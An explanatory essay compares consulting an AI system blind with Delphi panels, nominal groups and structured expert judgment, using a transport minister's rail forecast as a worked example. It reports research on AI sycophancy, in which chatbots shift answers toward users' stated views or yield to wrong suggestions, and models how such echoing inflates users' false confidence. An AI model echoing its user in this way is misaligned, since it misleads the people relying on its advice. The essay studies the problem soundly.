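# Consulting AI blind: what independent first estimates and anonymity in expert elicitation suggest

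## What is a blind consultation, and why would its answer say more?

In a blind consultation, the adviser records a judgment before learning what the person asking already thinks. Several established methods for eliciting judgments from human experts use a similar approach. In the Delphi method, panel members answer questionnaires in rounds and see an anonymous summary of one another's answers between rounds. In the nominal group technique, people in one room silently write down their ideas before anyone speaks. In structured expert judgment, which risk analysts use where data are scarce, experts state probabilities separately, and analysts often weight them by how well each expert did on questions with known answers. These methods all limit how much one person's judgment can influence another's, though they differ in what they hide and for how long. Blind consultation has an obvious use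 with AI systems, because it is easy to reveal one's own opinion while asking a chatbot a question. However, most of the evidence comes from human panels, and an AI system may not respond to another's opinion as a human expert does.

Suppose a transport minister believes that a new rail line will open on time, and she consults an AI system before telling parliament so. The minister is the principal, the person who consults the adviser and makes the decision, and the AI is the adviser. If she asks only whether the line will open by 1 December, and the documents she attaches don't reveal her opinion, the AI's answer is a first estimate, a judgment that its author records before seeing anyone else's on the question. If she writes that she is confident of the date and wants a second opinion, the answer is an exposed judgment, one made after its author has seen another person's position. Her own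 belief is also a first estimate if she wrote it down before reading the reply.

The worry about exposed judgments from AI is sycophancy, a system's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user believes or wants to hear. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces a popular definition to Sharma and colleagues, who described responses that match a user's beliefs in preference to the truth. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) require three things: a cue from the user, a shift of the answer towards that cue, and a resulting loss of "epistemic integrity", which includes factual grounding, scrutiny of the premises and independence. Agreement alone is therefore not sycophancy, and an AI that reached "yes" from the construction reports would be giving the minister sound advice, even if she had hoped for that answer. But a sound yes and a sycophantic yes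 would look the same to her. If she withholds her view, the AI has no cue to follow, so the other two conditions cannot arise.

### What a consultation can hide

Removing every cue is hard because cues include more than outright opinions. Li and colleagues also count leading questions, claims of expertise and emotionally framed statements. A minister who asks the AI to help draft the announcement of an on-time opening reveals her forecast without stating it.

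Another person's estimate, the name attached to it, and the identity of whoever is asking can each influence an AI's answer. If the minister's staff write that "one forecast" has the line opening on time, they have made the estimate anonymous by sharing it without the forecaster's name. Anonymity removes the influence of rank, but the number can still influence the AI, so an answer given after seeing an anonymous estimate is still an exposed judgment. Members of a Delphi panel are in this position from the second round on. If the minister's office instead asks without mentioning any forecast, the AI has no estimate to copy, but it can still guess from the sender's identity which answer would please.

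With AI systems, researchers can measure the effect of an estimate separately from the effect of whose estimate it is. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for testing language models (the systems behind chatbots), gives a model a prediction by some unspecified person, then the same prediction as the user's own, with only the other person replaced by "I". The shift in the model's answer between a version with no opinion and the third-party version measures the effect of the estimate, and any further shift when the prediction becomes the user's measures the effect of ownership. *BASIL* also treats a stated belief as evidence, so some shift is reasonable. A test that compares only "no opinion" with "the user's opinion" would not separate the reasonable shift from flattery.

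People worried that human experts' answers might depend on which side was asking long before they had that worry about AI. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), gives the example of an expert witness whom defendants regularly hire and whose income depends on strong testimony. He also reports a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Companies may fund drugs that already look promising, so the gap could arise without anyone slanting a conclusion. But a reader who knows only the conclusion can't tell whether someone slanted it, and the minister is in roughly the same position.

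### What agreement is worth

How much she loses by showing her hand depends on how often the AI merely repeats her, and a small calculation makes the loss visible. Say that the minister is right on calls of this kind 60% of the time, and that the AI, when it works from the evidence, is right 80% of the time. Let *s* be the echo rate, the share of cases in which the AI simply repeats her view. If she is right, the AI agrees with her in all the echoed cases and in 80% of the rest. If she is wrong, it agrees in all the echoed cases and in the 20% of the rest where it makes the same mistake. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of agreement, which measures how much more often she would meet agreement when she is right than when she is wrong:

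L = [s + (1 − s) × 0.8] / [s + (1 − s) × 0.2]

Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, her new odds are her prior odds multiplied by L. Her odds of being right start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. With no echoing, L is 4, so agreement raises the odds to 6 and her confidence should rise from 60% to 86%. At an echo rate of 0.5, L falls to 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and agreement raises her confidence to 69%. At an echo rate of 0.9, L is 0.98/0.92, barely above 1, and agreement raises her confidence only to 62%.

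| Echo rate *s* | How often the AI agrees | Chance she is right after agreement | Chance she is right after disagreement | How often she is right if she follows the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 86% | 27% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 69% | 27% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 95.6% | 62% | 27% | 62% |
| 1 | 100% | 60% | never occurs | 60% |

Unlike agreement, disagreement carries the same weight at any echo rate below 1. The AI can contradict the minister only when it is not echoing her, so the factor (1 − *s*) cancels from the numerator and denominator of the likelihood ratio, leaving 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. A "no" should therefore lower her estimate from 60% to 27%, even if the AI echoes her nine times in ten. But disagreement becomes rarer as the echo rate rises, falling from 44% of cases at *s* = 0 to 4.4% at *s* = 0.9.

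Whatever the echo rate, only a disagreement from the AI can change the minister's plan, so echoing harms her decisions by removing disagreements. The last column of the table shows how often she is right over many such decisions, assuming she always goes with the answer that the evidence now favours. If the AI never echoes her, she is right 80% of the time, as often as the AI itself. Each increase of 0.1 in the echo rate lowers her accuracy by two percentage points, until at *s* = 1 the AI always agrees with her and she is back at 60%.

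The calculation depends on the judges being independent, which here means that once the true answer is fixed, knowing one judge's error does not help you predict the other's. Independent judges may still agree often. Goldman, who takes the point from Richard Jeffrey, notes that any two judges who are even slightly reliable will tend to agree, because both are responding to the same facts.

Goldman proves the general result of which the minister's case is an instance. Let X and Y both assert some hypothesis H. The likelihood ratio of the joint assertion is the ratio for X alone, multiplied by a second term:

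P(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y follows X blindly, as a disciple follows a guru, both probabilities in this second term are 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time but does so equally often whether X is right or wrong, because the term is then 0.4/0.4. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". So occasional dissent does not make an adviser informative. In the minister's example, the AI is a non-discriminating reflector in a share *s* of cases and an independent judge in the others, and L is Goldman's second term.

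### Where the simple model bends

The numbers depend on four assumptions. The question has only two possible answers, and the AI is equally accurate whichever is true. The AI echoes the minister at the same rate whether she is right or wrong. When it does not echo her, its answer is independent of hers, given the true answer.

Blindness looks more valuable when there are more possible answers. With two options, two mistaken judges always agree, because there is only one wrong answer. Suppose the minister instead names one of five possible opening quarters, the accuracies stay the same, and the AI's errors are spread evenly over the four wrong quarters. If she is wrong, an independent AI now gives the same wrong answer only 5% of the time. Agreement without echoing then has a likelihood ratio of 16 and raises the probability that she is right from 60% to 96%. If the AI echoes her in half of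 its answers, agreement raises that probability only to 72%.

Evidence on AI systems most directly contradicts the assumption that the echo rate is constant. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked a language model each multiple-choice question many times to measure how much its answers varied, and then had a user suggest a different, incorrect option. The seven models gave way more often on the questions where their answers had varied more, by 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points on average, depending on the set of questions. The user pushed back after the model had answered, and a view stated at the outset may have a different effect. If the pattern carries over, the AI echoes the minister most on the questions it is least sure of, and its remaining disagreements come disproportionately from the questions it handles well. A "no" would then deserve more weight than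 the flat 27% implies.

Guo and colleagues also found that models yield more readily to plausible suggestions than to implausible ones. An AI's agreement could therefore still be some evidence that the minister is right, but only if her plausible views are also her true ones, so that the AI echoes true views more readily than false ones. That seems far from certain for the opening dates of railway lines.

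In practice, the most important assumption is that the minister knows *s*. Suppose the true echo rate is 0.9 and she thinks it is zero. She will hear agreement in nearly 96 cases out of 100 and believe each time that she has an 86% chance of being right, when the correct figure is 62%. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a related result for a longer exchange. Their user forms a hypothesis and shares it with a chatbot, which replies with examples drawn as though the hypothesis were true. The user, unaware of this, updates by Bayes' rule. Averaged over many such users, beliefs are the same after the exchange as before, but each user becomes more confident in the hypothesis they started with. The users' only mistake is to treat the replies as independent evidence; they otherwise reason correctly and don't wish for a particular answer.

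The experiment that accompanies the proof contains something close to a blind condition. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, with an AI supplying two further sequences. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Among people who worked with an unmodified chatbot, which could see their guesses, 5.9% found the rule. Among those whose AI drew its sequences from a fixed list regardless of their guesses, 29.5% did. With an AI told to contradict the guesses, 14.1% did, so the AI that ignored people's guesses did better than the one that deliberately opposed them. The comparison between the fixed list and the unmodified chatbot was exploratory, and more people dropped out of the fixed-list group than any other, so the size of the gap deserves some caution. The AI also supplied examples rather than opinions, so the study bears only indirectly on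 the minister's question.

In the one-shot calculation, she could learn the echo rate and discount the answer accordingly. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated 100-round conversations in which the user voices an opinion each round. With probability π, the chatbot picks the reply that best supports that opinion. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of two pieces of evidence, chosen at random. π plays much the same role as *s*, and the paper uses 50% to 70% as an order-of-magnitude figure for frontier models, based on 2025 measurements. Users almost never reached 99% confidence in something false with an impartial chatbot, but unsuspecting users did so in half of the conversations with a fully sycophantic one.

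Chandra and colleagues then gave the user full knowledge of the chatbot's strategy and had her infer π as she went along. False certainty became much rarer, but for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5 it stayed measurably above the rate with an impartial chatbot. Above that range it declined, because a user can soon recognise a source that agrees with everything. A source that echoes her only some of the time is harder to discount. Restricting the chatbot to true statements did not eliminate the problem, since a selection of true facts can support a false belief. These are simulations of an idealised reasoner, with parameters that the researchers chose for convenience, so they do not measure how often real users are misled. They are still evidence against the idea that a warning label could replace withholding the user's opinion from the chatbot.

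A reasonable objection to blind consultation is that a good adviser should take the minister's opinion into account, since ignoring it discards information if her 60% record reflects any. But when the adviser's answer already includes her opinion, she may count that opinion twice. Suppose the AI can report probabilities and initially puts an on-time opening at 80%, then hears that the minister expects one and correctly moves up to 86%. If she combines this 86% with her own 60% as though the two were independent, she gets 90%, which counts her opinion twice even though the AI didn't flatter her or make a mistake. If the AI gives her its first estimate of 80% instead, she can combine it with her own 60% once and get 86%.

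Goldman allows for another kind of adviser, who listens to the reasons for a view, thinks of objections that its holder never considered, and agrees only after answering them. Such agreement does support the view, because the adviser would not have agreed if the reasons had been bad. This is a good argument for passing on evidence, but a weaker one for passing on conclusions. The minister can often pass on the evidence alone, for example by attaching the contractor's letter about the signalling delay without adding that she dismisses it.

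### Answering apart and erring apart

Suppose that instead of asking one adviser a yes-or-no question, the minister asks *n* advisers how many months late the line will be and averages their replies. Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel, but it does not remove errors the advisers share, however many advisers there are.

The arithmetic is short. Let each estimate be equally good, with error variance σ² (the average squared miss, if the estimates are right on average), and let any two errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the average is σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. Independent estimates numbering *m* would have given σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* yields the effective number of independent estimates:

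m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones. Ten estimates with an error correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent estimates. As the number of estimates grows, this equivalent number approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, so at 0.5 no number of advisers is worth more than two independent ones. If each adviser typically misses by six months, the average of ten independent estimates misses by about 1.9 months, while the average of ten with a correlation of 0.5 misses by about 4.4. Asking a thousand more advisers would reduce that only to 4.2. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, concluded that an additional expert whose opinions correlate with those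 already consulted usually adds very little.

Advisers who never confer can still have correlated errors. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), quote a list of causes from Morris, who observed that experts mostly have access to the same basic information, that their training and methods overlap, and that they hear one another's opinions. Answering separately addresses only the last of these. In one study they describe, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine each forecast its yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had a mean correlation of 0.60. For experts in medicine, economics and sports, they cite figures between 0.76 and 0.97. These are correlations between judgments, which should be high among people who are all good at their work, so they can't be used directly as the correlations between errors in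 the formula for *m*. They do suggest that experts seldom bring entirely separate information.

Broomell and Budescu then model where the correlation between judges comes from. In their model, each judge takes a weighted average of the available cues and adds some random error. The correlation between judges rises with the correlation among the cues, the number of cues, and the similarity of the judges' weights, and the cues matter most. It falls as the judges become less reliable. This can mislead anyone who chooses advisers because they disagree, since two advisers may differ simply because both are erratic.

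The same issue came up in Goldman's correspondence with the philosopher John Pollock. Pollock proposed that, without evidence to the contrary, we may assume that one expert's holding an opinion has no bearing on whether another holds it, which would let us simply count the experts on each side. Goldman replied that people who work in one field very commonly take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same third parties, and that a layperson has good reason to expect this. Goldman's reply seems stronger. It also applies fairly strongly to AI models, whose shared errors need to be measured.

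For the minister, a shared source does the same harm as an echo. Suppose she keeps her view to herself, so *s* is zero, but in half of all cases she and the AI both just repeat the contractor's published timetable. She is right in 60% of those cases, as she is in the rest. The AI now matches her in all of that half, whether she is right or wrong, and answers independently in the other half. The calculation is the same as for *s* = 0.5, so when they agree, the chance that she is right rises to 69%, not the 86% it would reach if the AI always answered independently. Withholding her opinion more carefully wouldn't help, since the AI never had it. She would have to change what the AI works from, for instance by giving it the record of how late comparable lines have opened and leaving out the timetable.

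## Does anonymity make the Delphi method more accurate?

Delphi panels have usually estimated facts more accurately than ordinary meetings, but it is much less clear that anonymity is the reason. Delphi panels also differ from meetings in how members exchange information and how their answers are combined. Experiments that separate these differences have mostly tested the feedback members receive and rarely anonymity itself.

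### What RAND wanted to fix

RAND, the American research organisation that developed the Delphi method, dates it to the late 1940s and early 1950s. In an early study, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the experts' anonymous first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and further questionnaires narrowed the range to between 167 and 360. Nobody ever learned the right number, so the study could show that the experts' answers had converged but not that they had become more accurate. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described the aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group, which does not distinguish agreement from accuracy.

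Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, named three faults in committees, and Delphi has a remedy for each. The people who talk most sway the group, although talking a lot has little to do with knowing a lot, so Delphi uses anonymous questionnaires to limit their influence. Much of the conversation serves the members' interests rather than the problem, so a written summary between rounds replaces the irrelevant talk. Members also give way to group pressure, as the psychologist Solomon Asch had demonstrated in his conformity experiments, so the organisers take the median, or middle answer, at the end, which gives the panel a result without requiring anyone to agree. In this scheme, anonymity was mainly a remedy for dominance rather than conformity.

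### One panel, round by round

Suppose the transport minister's office asks five engineers how many months late the new rail line will be. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) describes the classical Delphi procedure, which starts with an open round in which the engineers say which issues matter and a facilitator turns their replies into a questionnaire. Most exercises skip this round and begin with fixed questions. Each engineer then answers alone, and their first estimates are 2, 6, 7, 8 and 20 months.

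The facilitator now sends every member controlled feedback, which is a summary of the panel's answers. Here it gives the median, 7, and the quartiles, 6 and 8, which mark off the middle half of the answers, without identifying who gave which answer. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) explains a version in which the engineers who said 2 and 20 would have to defend their figures or reconsider them, because those figures fall outside the quartiles. The engineers near the middle don't have to explain theirs, so dissenting takes more effort than agreeing, even when nobody knows who the dissenter is.

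Everyone then answers again, and these second answers are exposed judgments. The facilitator repeats the cycle until the answers stop changing much, then takes the median or mean of the last round as the panel's view. Rowe and Wright suggest that three structured rounds are generally enough, though the evidence is thin. One study found that accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, and another found that it rose until the fourth and then levelled off. They also warn that answers can stop changing while they are still far apart. If the engineer who said 20 months has solid grounds, it would be a mistake to add rounds in the hope that she gives in.

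Organisers have never agreed on a single design for the Delphi method. Daye (2018), who used RAND's archives and interviews about the method's early years, found that its inventors kept changing it throughout the first two decades. Two experiments on Delphi may therefore have tested rather different procedures.

### Do the answers improve, or just converge?

In 1968 Dalkey's team at RAND began testing the Delphi method on questions with known answers. They paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate facts from almanacs, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students were unlikely to know the answers but knew enough to make informed guesses. A typical group answered twenty questions, saw the median and quartiles of the group's answers to each, and answered again.

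Between the first and second rounds, the group's median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further away on 51, and stayed equally accurate on 80. So when accuracy changed, it improved 64% of the time, and none of the eleven groups got worse on more questions than it improved on. Chance alone would rarely produce that. But Dalkey did not find the improvement particularly impressive, and the answers drew together by much more than they improved. For a given amount of spread, the groups' errors were larger in the second round than in the first, and he concluded that the panels had converged too much. Judging the second round by how closely the students agreed would therefore have led to too much trust in their answers.

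To explain why the answers improved, Dalkey divided the students into "holdouts", who kept their first answer to a question, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts had mostly been more accurate to begin with, so when the swingers move towards the group, its average moves towards the holdouts, and usually towards the truth.

The rail panel shows how this works, and how it can fail. Suppose the engineers who said 6, 7 and 8 months keep their estimates, while those who said 2 and 20 each move halfway to the median, to 4.5 and 13.5. The mean falls from 8.6 to 7.8. If the line turns out to be six months late, the mean's error has shrunk from 2.6 months to 1.8. If it turns out to be ten months late, the error has grown from 1.4 months to 2.2. In both cases the range of answers has halved, from 18 months to 9, so the minister would find the convergence equally reassuring. The median stays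 at 7 because nobody's estimate crosses it.

In Dalkey's data, some people crossed the median when they revised their answers. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers more, as though the feedback had prompted them to use knowledge they had left out the first time. Dalkey called this the pull of the true answer and found it much weaker than the pull of the median. Groups that were already very accurate tended to become less accurate when they revised.

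Rowe and Wright found a similar pattern in their own 1996 experiment, in which the more accurate members changed their estimates less. They add that confidence could explain this instead. If the least confident members change their estimates most, a panel improves only when the more confident members know more, and the evidence that they do is mixed.

### Against a meeting

Dalkey also compared questionnaires with face-to-face discussion. Two groups of five graduate students each answered ten questions by discussion and another ten by four rounds of anonymous questionnaires. Each group used questionnaires for the questions the other group discussed. The questionnaire groups were more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion groups on 7, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in four. The discussions were also more orderly than most committee meetings, because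 a randomly chosen leader had the group list everything it knew, try several ways of reaching an answer and compare them.

In a second experiment, 23 people made first estimates, saw the group's median and quartiles, and estimated again. They then discussed the questions in groups of three (one group had two) and gave final individual estimates. After the anonymous feedback, the overall median was more accurate on eight questions and less accurate on four. After the discussions, it improved on nine and worsened on eight. Since the final estimates were individual, forced consensus can't explain the disappointing result of the discussions. But the discussions came after the feedback, when there may have been less room for improvement.

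Dalkey also cites a study by Campbell, in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Some used Delphi and the others chose their own methods. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 indices and the other forecasts on 2. Campbell then had each team meet to discuss its forecasts. Discussion worsened seven of the nine Delphi forecasts that were discussed and improved six of the nine from the other teams. The Delphi teams had started with better forecasts, so any change was more likely to make theirs worse.

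Rowe and Wright tallied the published comparisons in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). Delphi beat ordinary interacting groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. It beat "statistical groups", the averages of estimates by people who never interact, in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two.

The second tally is less decisive than it looks. In their 2001 chapter, Rowe and Wright explain that only five of the twelve favourable studies reported significant gains from round to round, and that two of these may have analysed the same data. The other seven found that Delphi did better more often than not, or only under some conditions. One of the unfavourable studies, by Gustafson and colleagues in 1973, found that Delphi panels ended up less accurate than their own first-round averages on seven of eight items. The tally also counts small and large gains equally.

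Among the studies comparing Delphi with meetings, Brockhoff (1975), which had mixed results, may matter most to the minister. It seemed to find Delphi more accurate than discussion on almanac questions but less accurate on forecasts. Rowe and Wright note that the forecasting questions may simply have been harder. Still, the opening date of a railway is a forecast, and Dalkey's large body of evidence comes entirely from almanac questions.

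### Which part does the work?

Hardly any of this evidence isolates the effect of anonymity. When a Delphi panel beats a meeting, anonymity is only one possible reason, because the panel's members also don't talk to each other, receive a summary of the group's answers, and don't have to agree. When a panel beats the average of its own first estimates, anonymity can't explain the improvement, because those estimates were also anonymous.

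| Comparison | Who sees names? | What else differs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi or a meeting | Only those in the meeting | Talk, feedback, how the group settles on an answer | Delphi ahead by 5 studies to 1 |
| Delphi or an average of first estimates | Nobody | Feedback and a chance to revise | Delphi ahead by 12 studies to 2 |
| Feedback or simply answering again | Nobody | Feedback | Mixed |
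| Feedback of reasons or of averages | Nobody | The content of the feedback | Reasons ahead in two studies; in Dalkey's, adding reasons to averages gained nothing |

Rowe and Wright describe no experiment that tests anonymity by giving two sets of panels the same questions, the same feedback and the same chance to revise, but attaching names to the estimates in only one set. They suggest that anonymity should help where disagreements are severe or politically awkward, but they list this among the points that rest on opinion, not evidence. The *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with their 1999 review, likewise says that the existing studies make it hard to identify which aspects of Delphi are related to accuracy.

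Hiding names could make a group more or less accurate. It should help if people defer to a colleague because he is senior or loud, but it discards useful information if they defer because he has built six railways. Rowe and Wright raise this second possibility, pointing out that members of a real committee know something of each other's strengths and weaknesses, or think they do, and can choose whom to believe. The students in most experiments had little such knowledge to lose, so the experiments may overstate the benefit of anonymity. They may also understate it, since a group of students has no director whom everyone is afraid to contradict.

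Researchers have tested feedback more directly, and the results conflict. In one of Dalkey's experiments, a group that answered again after 24 hours without feedback improved on nine questions and got worse on nine, while a group that saw the median and quartiles improved on eight and got worse on five. A third group, which answered again after half an hour without feedback, improved on four and got worse on seven. Dalkey concluded that people need feedback to improve. When the two groups without feedback later received it, the half-hour group improved on nine questions and got worse on five, but the 24-hour group improved on six and got worse on six. Later studies with no-feedback controls, reviewed by Rowe and Wright, suggest that feedback is unnecessary or even harmful.

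Rowe and Wright think the trouble is that most experimenters fed back only averages. A panel member who sees only a median learns what the others think but has no way to judge whether they are right, so this feedback may recreate the group pressure that Delphi was meant to remove. In their 1996 experiment, some panels saw averages, some saw the other members' reasons without averages, and some saw nothing before answering again. The panels that saw reasons improved most. Their members changed their forecasts less than the others did, but the changes they made tended to be towards the truth. A 1974 study by Best found that giving panels both reasons and averages could work better than giving them averages alone.

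Dalkey had found no benefit from reasons, but in his experiment only students whose estimates fell outside the interquartile range explained themselves, and the rest of the panel received a summary of those explanations along with the median. They may have paid more attention to the median than to the reasons. Dalkey also warned that his students were only adding opinions to other opinions, and that feeding back hard information might work better. Rowe and Wright's result seems more relevant to consultations because their panelists saw reasons without the average. But it comes from a single experiment, and no one has shown that the missing average explains the difference.

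It also matters what the panel members already know. In Sniezek's 1990 study, Delphi did no better than simply averaging estimates or holding a meeting, but all of her panel members had the same information, so they had nothing to learn from one another. Five engineers who have all read the contractor's timetable are in much the same position, whether or not they are anonymous.

### Sackman's objections

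The best-known attack on the method came from within RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that properly designed questionnaires and experiments should replace it except for informal use. In his 1975 book *Delphi Critique*, he accused practitioners of presenting collected opinions as systematic predictions, choosing "experts" by no repeatable standard, and mistaking "manipulated group suggestion" for real consensus. He also claimed that the opinions of experts and laymen were indistinguishable in most cases.

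Sackman has a good case on convergence, and Dalkey's own results support him. Members move towards the median largely because it is the median, so a narrow final range overstates how much the panel knows. But suggestion can't be the whole explanation. If members were only yielding to it, the panels' medians should have got worse about as often as they got better, and on questions with known answers they got better more often. This can be checked only when someone knows the answer, and organisations use Delphi mainly when nobody does. The bomb study's results, for example, would look the same whether its members had yielded to suggestion or learned something.

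Rowe and Wright cite a 1971 study by Jolson and Rossow that is modest evidence against Sackman's view of experts and laymen. Panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own fields and less accurate on questions from outside them. Rowe and Wright largely accept the complaints about careless early research, but they reply that many later experiments tested a stripped-down Delphi, with students, trivia and bare averages, so a poor result is weak evidence about the full method. A good result from such an experiment is weak evidence too, and they acknowledge that the studies vary too much to settle how well Delphi works in general.

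Sackman also objected that nobody has to answer for an anonymous judgment. Dalkey had described this as an advantage, saying that sharing the responsibility was "refreshing" and freed people from their inhibitions. Both views are plausible. Hiding an engineer's name makes it safer for her to say that the minister's favourite project will be two years late, but also to tick a box without thinking. Part of the conflict disappears if the names are hidden only from the other panel members, because a facilitator who knows who said what can still score the answers once the project is finished. The facilitator could also tell the panel in advance that this will happen.

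### The organiser stays in view

Anonymity reduces the influence of everyone in a Delphi exercise except the facilitator. She picks the panel, words the questions, edits the members' reasons and decides when to stop. Because the members never meet, she also has to pass on important information, as *The Delphi method*, a chapter of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, points out.

Wording alone can change answers a great deal. Rowe and Wright cite a 1940 survey in which 96% of respondents said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% said so when the question specified that this meant letting "radicals" hold meetings and express their views to the community. The added detail probably explains some of the drop, but the longer question also used an emotionally loaded word. Rowe and Wright therefore advise facilitators to leave out emotive terms and irrelevant details, and to frame questions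 evenly, for example by giving both the survival rate and the death rate.

The wording of the question from the minister's office can bias all five engineers in the same direction. Asking how many months late the line will be suggests that the office expects a delay, while asking whether the line is still on course for 1 December suggests that it expects the line to be on time. Since none of the engineers sees another's answer until the second round, any agreement this produces will seem independent. The engineers also know that the ministry is asking, so those who hope for its next contract may adjust their answers to please it, even if their names are hidden from one another.

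When an AI system is the only adviser, there are no other panel members whose identities could be hidden. The person whose opinion could sway the answer is the minister, and in a Delphi exercise she, or someone working for her, would be the organiser. So even a perfect experiment on anonymity among panel members would not show what happens when the minister conceals her own view. Delphi is a better model for the order of events, because each member commits to an answer before seeing anyone else's. In Dalkey's panels, seeing the other answers afterwards helped considerably more often than it hurt, though the gains were small. It helped partly because the more accurate people tended to keep their first answers. This does not show whether AI systems are also more likely to keep their accurate answers. The models that Guo and colleagues tested did give way more on questions where their answers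 had varied, but the suggestions they received were always wrong, so giving way could never have made an answer correct.

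## What does a group gain by writing before it talks?

Delphi keeps the members of a panel apart throughout. The nominal group technique, which Andrew Van de Ven and André Delbecq published in 1971, brings them into one room but delays the conversation until everyone has written something down. Groups that work this way list more ideas than ordinary meetings do. They may also estimate more accurately, but that is much less certain. Most of their advantage over a single person seems to come from averaging the written estimates, which requires no conversation.

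### From silent writing to a private vote

Suppose the minister's office brings its five engineers together and asks what could delay the rail line. The leader reads out the question, and the engineers write down their answers in silence. The group is called "nominal" because it is a group in name only during this silent phase. The engineers then go round the table, each reading out one item at a time, while the leader writes every item on a board and allows no debate. Next, the group discusses the items in turn to clarify and evaluate them, and the leader stops anyone from dominating. Finally, each engineer ranks the items privately, and the leader adds up the rankings. *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques* (Boje and Murnighan, 1978) describes a version in which the group alternates between votes and short discussions until it has a clear favourite.

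The engineers write in silence, without seeing one another's ideas, so each list is a first estimate. But they aren't anonymous. A junior engineer can see the director across the table while she writes, and she knows she will soon have to read her list aloud. Her vote is secret, but she casts it after hearing everyone else, so it is no longer a first estimate. Burton (1987) reported in *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity* that even very slight negativity could significantly influence the final vote.

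### More ideas, partly because nobody has to wait

Van de Ven and Delbecq tested their nominal technique in *The Effectiveness of Nominal, Delphi, and Interacting Group Decision Making Processes* (1974). Sixty groups of seven, which mixed students, teaching staff and administrators, had to work out a job description for university dormitory counsellors. Twenty groups used the nominal technique, twenty used Delphi and twenty only talked. The nominal and Delphi groups both produced significantly more ideas than the groups that only talked. The nominal groups' small lead over the Delphi groups could have been due to chance. Members of the nominal groups were also the most satisfied.

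Seaver (1978) points out in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals* that neither measure is much of a guide to the quality of a group's judgments. A job description has no correct answer, and a long list may contain many poor ideas. A longer list of possible causes of delay is useful to the minister, but she can't tell from it how likely the delay is.

In *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (1987), Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe considered three explanations for why talking groups produce fewer ideas: members might leave the work to others, fear looking foolish, or lose ideas while waiting to speak. In their most telling experiment, people sat in separate rooms, and in some conditions a signal light let each person speak only when nobody else was speaking. Those who had to wait produced far fewer ideas than those who could speak at any time, even when those waiting couldn't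 hear the others. Waiting, which Diehl and Stroebe called production blocking, explained most of the loss.

This is a good reason for five engineers to write before they talk, but a poor reason to consult an AI blind. The minister and the AI don't compete for a turn to speak, and the AI can write a long list of risks whether or not it knows her opinion. Withholding her opinion is therefore justified only if it makes what the AI writes more accurate.

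### Estimate, talk, estimate

When the task is to estimate a number, researchers often reduce the nominal technique to three steps known as estimate-talk-estimate. Each member writes an estimate, the group discusses the question, and each member privately writes a new estimate. The group's answer is the mean or median of these final estimates.

In the 1973 experiment by Gustafson and colleagues, Delphi did badly but estimate-talk-estimate did better. Groups of four judged the odds that a person of a given height was male or female. Some groups wrote individual estimates before and after talking, and others wrote them only after, so the two procedures differed only in the first written estimate. The groups that wrote first were more accurate. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of committing to an answer before a conversation.

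Later experiments did not clearly confirm the result. Seaver describes two from 1975 that compared similar sets of procedures, although their talking groups had to reach a consensus. On general-knowledge questions, Gough again found nominal groups the most accurate, but Seaver considers the margin too small to support a recommendation. Fischer asked for probabilities that first-year students would achieve certain grades, and found virtually no difference between the methods. He attributed much of the disagreement with Gustafson and colleagues to their use of odds, which can make small differences look large. On one of their questions, the true odds were 1.8 to 1, while the nominal groups averaged about 9.6 to 1 and the Delphi groups about 19 to 1. As probabilities, those are 64%, 91% and 95%, so both methods were far off by similar amounts.

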